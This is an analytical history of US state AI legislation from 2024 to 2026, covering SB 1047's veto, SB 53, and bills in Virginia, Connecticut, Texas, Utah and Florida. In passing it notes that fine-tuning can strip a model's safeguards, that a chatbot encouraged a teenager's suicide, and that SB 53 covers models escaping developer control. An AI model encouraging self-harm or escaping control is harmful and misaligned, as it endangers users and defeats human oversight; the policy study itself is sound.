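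Democrats in Congress probably hurt the bill more than any of these opponents, because they made a veto politically safe for a Democratic governor. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener on August 7 that she rarely commented on state bills but felt obliged to this time (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Members of California's delegation wrote to Newsom on August 15. Four days later, another letter told the Assembly's speaker that the amended bill was better but still had "substantial problems" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed".

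Pelosi represents San Francisco and has many friends and donors in technology. *Astral Codex Ten*, citing unnamed insiders, suggests that she also saw Wiener as a rival to her daughter for her seat, but her public objections matched those of colleagues who had no stake in the seat.

### The objections and the replies

The dispute over open models was the hardest to settle. A company such as Meta, which lets anyone download its models, can't monitor the copies or shut them down. CalChamber argued that nobody would release a large open model if they remained responsible for what strangers did with it. Calvin replied that a developer would be responsible only if its model had "materially enabled" the harm, and that the developer had to take reasonable care, not guarantee safety.

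That reply answers only part of the objection. The $10 million threshold protected people who modified a model but not the company that released it, a problem Assembly staff had pointed out in June. Leaked figures suggested that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, while the company said that fine-tuning on roughly 200,000, or one part in 65 million, could begin to change a model's behavior. If strangers can remove safeguards with so little training, the developer of an open model can promise very little about the copies. Opponents took this as proof that the bill would end open releases, while people worried about bioweapons took it as a reason not to release the most dangerous models openly.

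CalChamber also said the bill would hurt start-ups. The bill's $100 million floor on training costs excluded start-ups with smaller budgets. The head of a San Diego weather-forecasting company, who testified against the bill, agreed that it wouldn't cover his model but feared that large developers would hold back the models that small firms build on. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and took no position on the bill, told the committee that safety testing took weeks and cost between hundreds of thousands and a few million dollars. Even at $5 million, testing would cost 5 percent of the smallest training budget the bill covered.

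*Astral Codex Ten* suggested another test of the claim that the bill would devastate the industry. After the veto, shares of Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose about 0.5 percent on average, the same as the Nasdaq as a whole. Prediction markets had given the bill a 33 percent chance of becoming law, so the shares should have recovered about a third of any loss investors expected it to cause. If investors had expected the bill to cut these companies' value by a fifth, the shares should have risen about 7 percent. The effect of an expected 1 percent loss would have been too small to detect, and the test provides little evidence about start-ups, which have no listed shares.

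Many critics said the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. CalChamber compared a model's developer to an engine designer who has to answer for every car anyone later builds with the engine. The digital-rights group EFF borrowed an example from Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argued that a phishing email is just an email, so the only way to stop a model from writing phishing emails is to stop it from writing emails.

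Although Anthropic wanted a narrower bill, it gave the best answer to the comparison between AI developers and laptop makers. It said that a laptop maker can't prevent a terrorist from using its laptop, but a developer can train an AI system to refuse to help with an attack. The phishing example also fits the bill badly, because only disasters counted as critical harms. CalChamber told legislators in its late-August *Floor Alert* that the definition covered automated phishing campaigns, but it covered only those that caused mass casualties or $500 million in damage.

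CalChamber and the U.S. Chamber also wanted the federal government to write the rules, and pointed to federal guidance already in progress. Wiener agreed that one national law would be better but said he didn't expect Congress to pass one, and Amodei made the same prediction in his letter. CalChamber's witness warned that companies would build their models in other states. Wiener answered that the bill applied to any company doing business in California, wherever it trained its models.

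### Polls with different wording

Both sides used polls, and the results depended on the wording. Opponents released a poll that supporters said described the bill in a badly biased way. *Astral Codex Ten* parodies the question as whether people like a "horrible bill" that would create a "giant bureaucracy". People from both camps then agreed on a neutral description. In a poll using that description, Californians favored the bill by 62 to 25 percent, with strong support among Republicans, Democrats and technology workers.

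The jointly worded poll is the better evidence of what people thought after hearing the bill explained. Most had probably never heard of it before, which would also explain why a loaded description could change their answers so easily. A governor deciding whether to sign has to guess how many voters will remember his choice, and he can't infer that from a 62 percent result among people who have just learned about the bill. Pepper Culpepper argues that business does best when voters aren't paying attention, and SB 1047 got a lot of attention in San Francisco and Washington but little almost anywhere else.

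### Newsom's reasons and the other explanations

Newsom wrote in his veto message that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He also wanted regulation to depend on where and how people use a system.

*Astral Codex Ten* found this absurd and wrote that the constituency for rejecting the bill because it ignored small models was "zero". But CalChamber had made almost the same argument a month earlier, writing in a floor alert that the bill was both too broad and too narrow, since cheaper models could still cause critical harms "unchecked". CalChamber wanted a definition based on what a model can do instead of what it cost, and was not asking the state to regulate small models. Either opponents' arguments had reached the governor's office, or his staff had thought of them independently.

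Newsom's later actions make it hard to accept that his objection about size decided the veto. After the veto he set up a working group on frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), and a year later he signed SB 53, which also applies only to large developers. SB 53 relies on disclosure and has neither the compulsory audits nor the liability rules of SB 1047. This difference is equally consistent with Newsom himself objecting to how much SB 1047 demanded and with him listening to companies that did.

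Many supporters blamed donors. Conway helped organize technology companies against the 2021 attempt to recall Newsom and gave $200,000 to the anti-recall campaign himself. *Astral Codex Ten* names two other wealthy opponents of the bill, the investor Reid Hoffman and Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan. Opponents therefore had access to Newsom, and he owed at least one of them a favor, but this doesn't show that he vetoed the bill in return. The blog says only that Conway "apparently" lobbied against the bill, and it concedes that his AI investments were no larger than those of many other people, so he may simply have believed what he said.

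Others pointed to Newsom's presidential ambitions, reasoning that a likely candidate would want Silicon Valley's money and wouldn't want blame for driving its companies away. This explanation has the least evidence, since it rests on guessing what an ambitious politician would do. The jointly worded poll suggests such a politician could also have gained by signing.

Each side pointed to financial interests on the other. Supporters noted that Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who attacked the bill in *Fortune*, had founded a start-up worth over $1 billion with money from Andreessen Horowitz. Newsom named her as an adviser on the day of the veto. Opponents had earlier accused Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, of having a stake in a safety company that would profit from the bill, and he gave up the stake.

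Pressure from Newsom's own party is the best documented explanation for the veto, because the letters are public and dated. It doesn't rule out the others. Donors, members of Congress and CalChamber were all telling him the same thing, and he may have been convinced by it as well as finding it convenient. Legislators could have overridden the veto with two-thirds of each chamber. The Senate had the votes, but the Assembly's 48 fell six short, and no California legislature had overridden a governor in more than forty years.

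### Why the safety and ethics camps didn't combine

The groups that had fought for limits on hiring software and face recognition were mostly missing from this coalition. The American Civil Liberties Union, the Center for Democracy & Technology and Consumer Reports, which were involved in Colorado that spring, are not on either committee's list of supporters and opponents.

EFF is listed as "support if amended", and its lobbyist repeated those words at the June hearing. Bauer-Kahan, surprised to hear that position among the opponents, said EFF had thrown her off. But EFF wanted little of the bill. In March, EFF (2024) had asked the chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee to cut it down to CalCompute, which would have removed every safety duty. EFF feared that vague terms would leave only the richest companies able to comply, and that identity checks on cloud customers would give the state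 troubling access to private records. It also wrote that a focus on long-term catastrophe "pulls attention away from AI-enabled harms that are directly before us".

Many AI ethics researchers, who study present harms such as discrimination and surveillance, had been saying this for years. EFF relied on two of them, Narayanan and Kapoor, to argue against holding models responsible. Some on the left went further and suspected AI companies of using talk of extinction to advertise their products. *Astral Codex Ten* says it had dismissed that accusation as a smear and realized only during the fight that people might sincerely believe it.

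The bill also offered these groups little. A company could have sold software that rejected every disabled job applicant without causing what the bill defined as a critical harm. Wiener had refused to include a private right of action, the clause that civil-rights and privacy groups most often ask for. Their own California bill that year was AB 2930, Bauer-Kahan's bill on automated decisions. Legislators shelved it in the same weeks, after amendments that Consumer Watchdog said had removed state and local agencies from its coverage.

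CalCompute was the one part of the bill that nearly everyone liked. EFF, Mozilla (writing with two other organizations that develop open AI) and even Chamber of Progress praised it, but it did not lead any of them to support the bill.

Unions gave scattered support. The Senate committee's April summary mentioned "labor organizations" in favor but listed only one, a council of iron workers. SEIU California, the state branch of the service employees' union, had registered support by June, though its lobbyist arrived late to the hearing and gave her name and position. SAG-AFTRA came in near the end, after the Assembly vote. Its members worried mainly about companies copying their voices and faces, which the bill didn't address. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who opposed the bill, noted that Encode Justice had recruited more than a hundred of these actors and that some of them backed the bill while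 dismissing the danger it was about.

The sponsors had their own reasons not to court these allies. Their best argument to legislators was that the bill required AI companies to do only what they had already promised. Adding rules on job losses, deepfakes or discrimination would have ruined that argument and given more industries a reason to fight the bill. It might also have driven away the scientists, start-up founders and laboratory employees who liked AI but disliked most regulation of it.

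After the veto, some AI safety advocates doubted that moderation had gained them anything. Rob Wiblin, host of a podcast popular in the safety movement, asked whether they should join a "popular front" behind one large bill that also addressed the concerns of unions and actors. Ball called this an "unholy alliance" and advised them to split SB 1047 into parts, such as audits, whistleblower protection and transparency, and seek agreement on one at a time. *Astral Codex Ten* replied that Wiener had already watered the bill down and that the industry had ignored the concessions. In 2025 Wiener followed an approach close to Ball's advice with SB 53, which kept transparency, whistleblower protection and CalCompute but left out the clauses that CalChamber had fought hardest.

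## Virginia, Connecticut and Texas: governors and broad AI bills, 2024 to 2026

By the time Colorado passed its AI Act, the act's sponsor had been working with legislators in other states on a text they could also use. In early 2025, legislators in more than a dozen states introduced similar bills, according to Pluribus News' *Youngkin AI veto signals growing anti-regulation push* (2025). Virginia's bill reached the governor's desk. Connecticut's bill was older than Colorado's and had already died once because the governor opposed it. In Texas, the sponsor dropped most of his bill's provisions before either chamber voted on it.

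### Virginia's veto

Delegate Michelle Lopes Maldonado, a Democrat and former technology lawyer, sponsored HB 2094 and modeled its structure on Colorado's law. Developers would have had to tell their customers what a system was for, how they had tested it and what could go wrong. Deployers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, write impact assessments, tell people that software was evaluating them, and hear appeals. Only the attorney general could have enforced it. The bill was weaker than Colorado's law on most details.

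| | Colorado AI Act, 2024 | Virginia HB 2094, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Software covered | Helps make a decision and could change the result | Designed to make decisions, or to be the principal basis for them |
| Public benefits such as Medicaid | Covered | Not covered |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | Not required |
| Penalty per violation | Up to $20,000 | $1,000 to $10,000 |
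| Time to fix a violation | None | 45 days |

Most of the Virginia terms come from Andrews's *Virginia Legislature passes AI bill, but unclear if governor will sign it* and the Washington Examiner's *Critics of Virginia AI bill claim economy is at risk* (2025).

The bill passed the House 51–47 and the Senate 21–19. The House then accepted the Senate's version 52–46 on February 20, according to VPAP's *HB2094* (2025). Democrats held exactly 51 seats in the House and 21 in the Senate, so Maldonado needed every Democratic senator's vote. This probably helps explain why the bill had so many exemptions. Maldonado told a Senate committee that every group that approached its members had got something into the bill and failed to get something else.

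Few groups actively supported the amended bill. The Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, testified for the bill. It liked a clause that let companies reuse assessments they had written for another state's law, according to its *Victory in Virginia* (2025). Verizon and the Broadband Association of Virginia told the Senate committee that they supported the amended text.

The consumer groups that had backed Colorado's act, at least by the end, opposed this bill unless legislators amended it. Consumer Reports (2025) objected, as CDT had to Colorado's early text, that vendors and their customers could avoid the law by the way they described their software. Both cited New York City as a warning.

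Its letter described a résumé-screening program that had identified playing high school lacrosse and being named Jared as predictors of success at work. HB 2094 would have required the developer of such a program to document it, but not to test it for unequal results before selling it. The bill would also have let a company withhold trade secrets from the attorney general, the only official who could enforce the law, and refuse an appeal if the company judged that it was not in the applicant's "best interest".

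The Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Consumer Federation of America wrote to senators asking for a private right of action (EPIC, 2025). They also asked legislators to delete language that excluded people acting in a "commercial or employment context" from the definition of a consumer, because it could leave out workers.

Even a weak law would have given Virginians some rights they didn't have. But Consumer Reports feared that judges would also apply the bill's softer "reasonable care" test to older civil-rights laws. A poor AI law could also have spread to other states, as Virginia's 2021 privacy law had.

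Business groups wanted a veto for the opposite reason. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) wrote to Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, on the day the Senate voted. It argued that legislators hadn't checked whether existing law already covered the harms, and that the bill, unlike the state's privacy law, had no explicit relief for small businesses. Chamber of Progress warned that the bill could turn Virginia from an AI hub into a "ghost town". NetChoice and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, likened the bill to European Union regulation. The conservative group ALEC Action (2025) urged Youngkin to rely on existing consumer-protection and anti-discrimination laws.

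Youngkin took no public position while legislators debated the bill, then vetoed it on March 24. His message, *Governor's Veto* (Virginia Governor's Office, 2025), closely follows the business groups' arguments. He wrote that existing laws protect consumers, that a "rigid framework" couldn't keep up with a fast-moving industry, and that the bill would burden start-ups without large legal departments. He also feared it would reduce jobs and investment, but did not estimate the losses.

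The argument about existing law is partly right. A landlord who rejects tenants because of their race breaks the law whether or not software is involved. But an applicant who doesn't know that software scored her is unlikely to find out that it treated her unfairly, and HB 2094 would have required the landlord to tell her in at least some cases. The objection about small firms was easier to address, because a Virginia governor can send a bill back with proposed amendments, and Youngkin could have asked for an exemption. He didn't, which suggests he objected to having such a law at all.

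Overriding Youngkin's veto would have taken two-thirds of each chamber, and Democrats were far short of that. He vetoed 157 of 915 bills that year, including this one (Schmidt, 2025, *Democrats fail to override Youngkin vetoes in largely symbolic showdown*).

The consumer groups probably didn't decide the result. They had failed to turn any Democratic senator against the bill, and Youngkin vetoed it for nearly the opposite reasons. But they may have made the veto easier to defend. EPIC wrote in *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025) that it was "pleased to see it vetoed."

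### Connecticut's governor and the bills that never reached him

Senator James Maroney of Connecticut had a governor from his own party, Ned Lamont, and a larger Democratic majority than Maldonado had. His SB 2, which was meant to prevent algorithmic discrimination, passed the Senate 24 to 12 in April 2024, with every Democrat in favor and every Republican against.

Lamont, a former businessman, worried that a burdensome law would send AI start-ups to Georgia or Texas, according to Fortune (2024). His economic development department testified against the bill, and the Consumer Technology Association told legislators that it threatened the industry. House Speaker Matt Ritter, also a Democrat, had warned Maroney that he was unlikely to call a vote unless Maroney dealt with the administration's objections to the first seven sections. Maroney narrowed those sections, but not enough to resolve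 the objections. "We're stuck between him and the governor," Ritter said, according to Connecticut Public (2024).

Lamont told reporters that he would veto the bill, and the House let it die at the May 8 deadline, according to *Sweeping Artificial Intelligence Bill Stalls in House* (2024) from CBIA, the state's main business association. Connecticut's legislature can override a veto with two-thirds of each chamber, and 24 of 36 senators is exactly two-thirds. But if Ritter had called the bill, he would have had to ask House Democrats to vote for it against their own governor's wishes, and then perhaps to override his veto.

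In 2025 Maroney tried to build a bigger majority. His new SB 2 again required companies to assess their systems for discrimination. On the morning of the Senate debate in May, he announced a milder version that would have spared companies punitive damages if they followed a recognized framework for managing AI risk. By that night he had removed the discrimination sections, according to Pluribus News' *Conn. Senate passes revised AI bill*. The remaining bill, which exempted health care, required companies to tell people when AI was making consequential decisions about them, made it a crime to spread fake intimate images, and paid for job training.

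The Senate passed this version 32–4, with seven of the eleven Republicans voting yes. Senator Gary Winfield, a New Haven Democrat, voted for it but said it had a "glaring hole". He told colleagues that the deleted sections had been important to the Black and Puerto Rican Caucus, according to CT Mirror (2025). Maroney said he was disappointed that he hadn't built a coalition big enough to keep them.

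The deletions won over Republican senators but not Lamont, who disliked state-by-state regulation in general and called it a "patchwork quilt". Ritter said he would love to call a vote if Maroney had reached a deal with the administration, but there was no deal. Lamont threatened another veto, and the House never took up the bill. Legislators separately passed the ban on fake intimate images and some money for AI education, according to CT Mirror (2025), and Maroney got some housing protections into an update of the state's privacy law.

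| | SB 2, 2024 | SB 2, 2025 | SB 5, the CART Act, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to guard against algorithmic discrimination | In the bill the Senate passed | Removed hours before the Senate vote | None |
| Senate vote | 24–12 | 32–4 | 32–4 |
| House vote | None | None | 131–17 |
| Lamont | Threatened a veto | Threatened a veto | Signed |

Lamont and Maroney wrote the 2026 bill together, with Attorney General William Tong, according to the Connecticut Governor's Office's *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (2026). Maroney added parts of two bills that Lamont had requested. One set up a regulatory sandbox, a program in which companies can test products without fear of enforcement. The other set rules for children's use of social media and chatbots, which the governor now wanted to regulate. The lobbies that usually press him to wait had weaker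 arguments on this subject, and a senator had told colleagues about a teenager who killed himself after a chatbot encouraged him.

The result, the Connecticut Artificial Intelligence Responsibility and Transparency (CART) Act, is long but requires fairly little of most businesses. Davis Polk's *Connecticut enacts sweeping AI legislation addressing multiple AI applications and use cases* (2026) likened it to about six ordinary bills combined. Companion chatbots must remind users that they aren't human and refer people in distress to crisis services. Companies must disclose whether mass layoffs are related to AI. Frontier-model companies can't discipline employees for reporting catastrophic risks.

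Employers must tell workers and job applicants when AI is a "substantial factor" in a decision about them. Maroney told Pluribus News, for *Connecticut legislators pass sweeping AI bill*, that the governor's office asked him to remove a clause requiring employers to give a general explanation of an unfavorable decision. The employment rules require no risk assessments, according to Holland & Knight's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026), and apply only to systems that employers deploy from October 2027, which gives opponents until then to get the rules changed.

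The act also clarifies that using automated software doesn't excuse an employer from anti-discrimination law. Lamont had proposed a similar statement in 2025 as part of his alternative to Maroney's bill, so the governor's position became law on the subject Maroney had originally set out to regulate.

Maroney gave up the most, but Lamont also shifted his position, signing several new duties into law after warning against them. Senator Paul Cicarella, the senior Republican on Maroney's committee, backed both the 2025 and 2026 versions. His colleague Rob Sampson complained of receiving three or four complete rewrites in about 24 hours, according to CT Mirror (2026). Some digital-rights groups objected that the social media rules would force companies to check every user's age and so collect more personal data.

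The technology lobbies still opposed the bill in public, with CCIA calling it "overly broad" and NetChoice urging legislators to wait for federal rules. Their opposition no longer mattered much once Lamont's office had agreed on the text with the sponsor.

### Texas keeps the title and changes the bill

Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican, filed two versions of the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA). The first, HB 1709, would have required companies to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination in consequential decisions, complete impact assessments and notify the people affected. It drew "aggressive pushback" from technology companies and free-market groups, according to Transparency Coalition's *Revised version of Texas TRAIGA passes House, heads to Senate* (2025). On March 14, 2025, Capriglione filed HB 149 instead, which placed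 most of its duties on government agencies. The House passed it 146–3 in April, and Governor Greg Abbott signed it in June.

HB 149 dropped nearly all the routine requirements for private companies, including the assessments and the general duty of care. The main rules left for companies were bans on anyone developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to encourage suicide, violence or crime, to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group, or to produce sexual images of children.

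Because the Texas act requires intent, its discrimination ban is much narrower than Colorado's. Suppose a landlord's software rejects Black applicants twice as often as white applicants with similar finances, and nobody intended it. Colorado's 2024 act would have required the landlord to look for that risk and try to prevent it. Under the Texas act, a difference in results isn't enough to prove intent, so the attorney general would have no case unless he could show that someone meant to discriminate. Federal housing law might still apply.

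The law's penalties reach $200,000 for a violation that a company can't fix, which is the highest in the country and ten times Colorado's maximum. Only the attorney general can seek them, and companies get 60 days to fix what they can. Most AI vendors have no intention of breaking the law, so they would pay nothing.

The industry also got things it wanted. The act overrides city and county rules on AI, sets up a sandbox, and exempts most AI training from the state's biometric law. An ordinary software company was therefore probably better off with HB 149 than with no law, which can't be said of HB 1709.

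Republican legislators had their own reasons to pass a bill. The act bars government agencies from scoring citizens on their social behavior, and from using AI to identify people by biometric data gathered online without consent if this would violate their rights. Limits on government surveillance appeal to many conservatives who dislike regulating business. The March version was also meant to stop AI systems from discriminating by political viewpoint. Legislators also wouldn't have another regular session until 2027.

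Matthew Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a supporter of stronger laws, told Pluribus News that there was never an expectation that states like Texas would pass "strong AI regulation" in 2025. Capriglione also faced pressure at a different stage than Maroney did. Companies and conservative groups won changes to the Texas bill before its first floor vote, without a public veto threat from Abbott. A sponsor who needs the votes of legislators who listen to those groups may accept changes without hearing from the governor.

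### When the governor wasn't the obstacle

In Connecticut, Lamont decided much of the text over three years by threatening a veto. He never had to use one, because Ritter wouldn't hold a vote on a bill that Lamont had threatened to veto. If governors were the main obstacle to such laws, a friendlier governor should have made them easier to pass, and Virginia soon provided a test of that.

Democrats won full control of Virginia's government in November 2025, but Maldonado planned a bill limited to health care, narrower than the one Youngkin had vetoed, according to Fisher Phillips' *Virginia Lawmaker Reveals Plan to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (2025). She was also wary of a private right of action, recalling that Democrats had lost power the last time they had full control and passed many laws quickly.

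In 2026, Virginia's House technology committee shelved most AI bills until 2027, according to VPM News' *Most artificial intelligence legislation in Virginia was tabled until 2027* (2026). The shelved bills included modest ones, such as a bill that would have made health insurers disclose how they use AI on claims. Delegate Cliff Hayes, the Democrat who chaired the committee, required that an AI bill not conflict with the state's privacy law, cost the state much, or endanger federal broadband money, which President Trump had threatened to withhold from states with "onerous" AI laws.

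Hayes said more than $800 million in broadband money was at risk. Senator Saddam Salim, the Democrat who sponsored the insurance bill, doubted that it would have cost the state anything and called the order a "smoke screen" for moving slowly, according to Cardinal News' *AI bills faced a logjam in the General Assembly* (2026). His criticism has some support, because Hayes also thought many of the bills were premature and poorly designed. Governor Abigail Spanberger's office also cited the broadband money, so it is unclear whether she would have signed a broad bill.

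Connecticut's legislators faced the same federal threat that spring and passed the CART Act anyway. Maroney reasoned that the state was already a target because it votes Democratic. Connecticut also had less money to lose, because its allocation from the broadband program was about a tenth of Virginia's.

Two Republican states are better tests, because their governors wanted states to act. In Utah, Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, sponsored HB 286, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (Utah Legislature, 2026). It would have protected whistleblowers and required developers of frontier models to publish safety and child-protection plans and summaries of their risk assessments, whereas the other bills covered consequential decisions. A House committee backed it unanimously.

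On February 12, the White House sent Utah's Senate majority leader a one-sentence memo saying the administration was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and calling it an "unfixable bill" (White House's *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026)). That left nothing to negotiate, whereas Lamont's objections had given Maroney something to amend. Governor Spencer Cox, a Republican, publicly defended the states' right to regulate, according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026). But the House majority leader, Casey Snider, moved to set the bill aside during the floor debate, and it never got a final vote (UPR, 2026).

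The memo is the most likely reason, since the bill had cleared committee easily. Utah's session lasts only 45 days, though, and many bills run out of time. Some Republicans resented the pressure. More than fifty legislators from 22 states asked Trump in March to ease the pressure, according to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). Narrower Utah bills on chatbots and deepfakes kept moving after the memo, as Cabrera (2026) reported in *As White House blocks Utah AI bill*.

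In Florida, Republican Governor Ron DeSantis was the main advocate for an "AI Bill of Rights" that would, among other things, have let parents control their children's use of chatbots. The state Senate passed it 35–2 in March 2026. House Speaker Daniel Perez, also a Republican, said that Washington should regulate AI, according to WUSF (2026), and the House never voted on the bill.

DeSantis put the subject on the agenda of a special session in April, and the Senate passed the bill again, 37–1. Perez again refused to hold a vote, this time because nobody had filed a bill before the session began, according to *Florida Speaker Kills DeSantis AI Safeguards Bill* (Mitchell, 2026). Perez may well have agreed with the White House about federal rules. But the House under him had been hostile to most of DeSantis's ideas, according to *Florida's 'AI Bill of Rights'* (Caputo, 2026), so it might have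 refused this one even without pressure from Washington.

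## Frontier-model laws in California and New York, 2025 to 2026

California and New York had already passed frontier-model laws when Utah's bill failed in early 2026 after the White House objected. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on condition that legislators rewrite it afterward to resemble the California law. AI safety groups, which had lost in 2024, supported both laws. By then their allies in the legislatures had dropped the most disputed part of SB 1047, which would have made companies liable for disasters.

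### Newsom's expert group

In his veto message, Newsom agreed that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe, but wrote that any rules had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". He then appointed a working group to advise him, led by Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who had publicly attacked SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley.

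The group published its final report in June 2025. The report endorsed no bill but recommended that developers disclose how they assess and reduce severe risks and that they report accidents to the government. It suggested protecting employees who raise safety concerns even when their employer has broken no law. It also stressed independent evaluation of companies' safety work. The group argued that developers know more about their models than anyone else, and recalled that tobacco companies had hidden what they knew about lung cancer.

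Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, had kept his new bill narrow until then. The text that the Senate approved 37–0 in May covered whistleblowers and CalCompute, a public computing cluster also proposed in SB 1047. In July he added requirements for safety plans and incident reports, based on the group's recommendations. That month he also wrote to Google, Meta and OpenAI to ask for their views, according to Project Liberty (2025), a technology-policy newsletter.

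Newsom could now reject these ideas only by rejecting advice he had commissioned. The newsletter Transformer made this point in *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* while the bill was pending. The report didn't bind him, but it took away the reason he had given for the veto.

### From liability to disclosure

SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, the same computing threshold as SB 1047. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

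A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what safeguards it applies, how it protects the model from theft, and how it uses outside testers. The state sets no standard for any of these, but the developer must follow its own framework. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

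The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model. About every three months, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally. Developers below the revenue threshold publish only basic facts, such as a model's release date and intended uses.

The risks covered are "catastrophic", meaning that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion worth of property. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping its developer's control.

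The table compares the bill Newsom vetoed with the one he signed.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs | Over 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| Safety plan | Published, plus a duty to take reasonable care | Published, and the company must follow it |
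| Release of dangerous models | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Required from 2026 | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Highest penalty | 10 percent of the model's computing cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |
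| Damages after a disaster | Attorney general could seek them | No new liability |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Required | Not required |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and some contractors | Employees who work on safety risks |
| CalCompute | Included | Included |

For a model that cost $200 million to train, the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $20 million under SB 1047 to $1 million under SB 53. But SB 53 is stricter in one respect. If a company promises in its framework to have outsiders test every model for bioweapons knowledge, then skips the test to meet a launch date, it has broken the law even if nobody is hurt. Under the final text of SB 1047, the state could have collected civil penalties only after harm or when danger was imminent. Companies could limit their liability under SB 53 by promising less in their frameworks.

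Wiener made many of the cuts on September 5, a week before the final votes. Until then, the bill required independent audits from 2030, set penalties as high as $10 million, and protected contractors who reported risks. It also let the attorney general update the definition of a covered developer, a power the amendments replaced with a yearly report to the legislature. Wiener also accepted a ban on local rules for frontier models. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the changes were meant to address opponents' concerns.

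Nobody outside the negotiations knows which company asked for which cut. San Francisco Public Press (2026), a nonprofit news outlet, requested Wiener's correspondence with the industry, but he didn't respond, and legislative officials withheld the records under an exemption for lawmakers' letters.

SB 53 is still close to what Anthropic requested in July 2024, including the 15-day deadline and the narrower whistleblower protection. But it left out the liability for bad safety plans that Anthropic, one of the companies the law regulates, had proposed at the same time.

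### More supporters, quieter opponents

Two of SB 53's three sponsors, the youth organization Encode and Economic Security California Action, had also sponsored SB 1047. The third was the Secure AI Project, a safety group. More than 50 organizations registered support. Many were again AI safety groups, but the list now included the state's labor federation, Common Sense Media, and parents' groups such as Mothers Against Media Addiction.

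On September 24 a coalition that had spent years fighting social media companies wrote to Newsom in support of the bill. In its letter, published by Encode (2025), the coalition said that policymakers had failed to act when social media was new and that the same companies were now leading the AI race. This argument was probably easier for most voters to understand than one about bioweapons. Neither the American Civil Liberties Union nor the Electronic Frontier Foundation appears on the lists of supporters or opponents, so the safety and civil-liberties camps remained largely divided.

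Labor may also have had a more practical interest. The 14-member body that will plan CalCompute has three seats for unions, and it must consider in its report how to give work to existing public employees.

Anthropic endorsed the bill on September 8, three days after the amendments. It argued that companies under competitive pressure might otherwise cut back their safety and disclosure programs. It also said that it and several rivals already did most of what the bill required, so the bill would require few changes from Anthropic. According to San Francisco Public Press, Anthropic spent $200,000 lobbying on the bill.

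OpenAI never took a public position on SB 53 by name. In August Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, wrote to Newsom asking California to treat companies as compliant if they met federal or European standards (*California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53*). OpenAI (2025) also warned that state rules might have hindered the Space Race. The signed law grants part of Lehane's request by letting the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal rule in place of its own incident reports if the federal rule is at least as strict.

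Meta's spokesperson called SB 53 a step toward balanced regulation, according to TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*. Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047 and later advised the White House on AI, called SB 53 a "victory for reasonable voices". Executives at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz remained hostile, arguing that California and New York risked exceeding a state's constitutional power over interstate commerce.

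The trade associations also softened their opposition. In June 2024, nineteen opposed SB 1047 outright. By September 2025, only five groups opposed SB 53 outright, including Chamber of Progress and the software lobby BSA. Four more, including the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), opposed it unless legislators amended it.

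CalChamber, TechNet and CCIA wanted 60 days to fix violations and objected to a $1 million fine for what might be a paperwork error. They also complained that the bill left out small developers. On this point they could quote Newsom's experts, who had warned in their report against thresholds based on company size and given the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. The bill did depart from the report on thresholds, and also on audits, where the change benefited the industry. Wiener had good reason to ignore the experts on thresholds, because covering small developers would have revived the complaint that the state was crushing start-ups.

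The Assembly passed SB 53 by 45–7 on September 12 (California Senate Rules Committee, 2025), and the Senate agreed to the changes 29–8 the next day (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). SB 1047 had passed 48–16 and 30–9. SB 53 was much milder and had a broader coalition behind it, yet it got slightly fewer yes votes in each chamber, though absences late in a session make such small differences hard to interpret. The legislature had been willing to pass a frontier law all along, but Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53.

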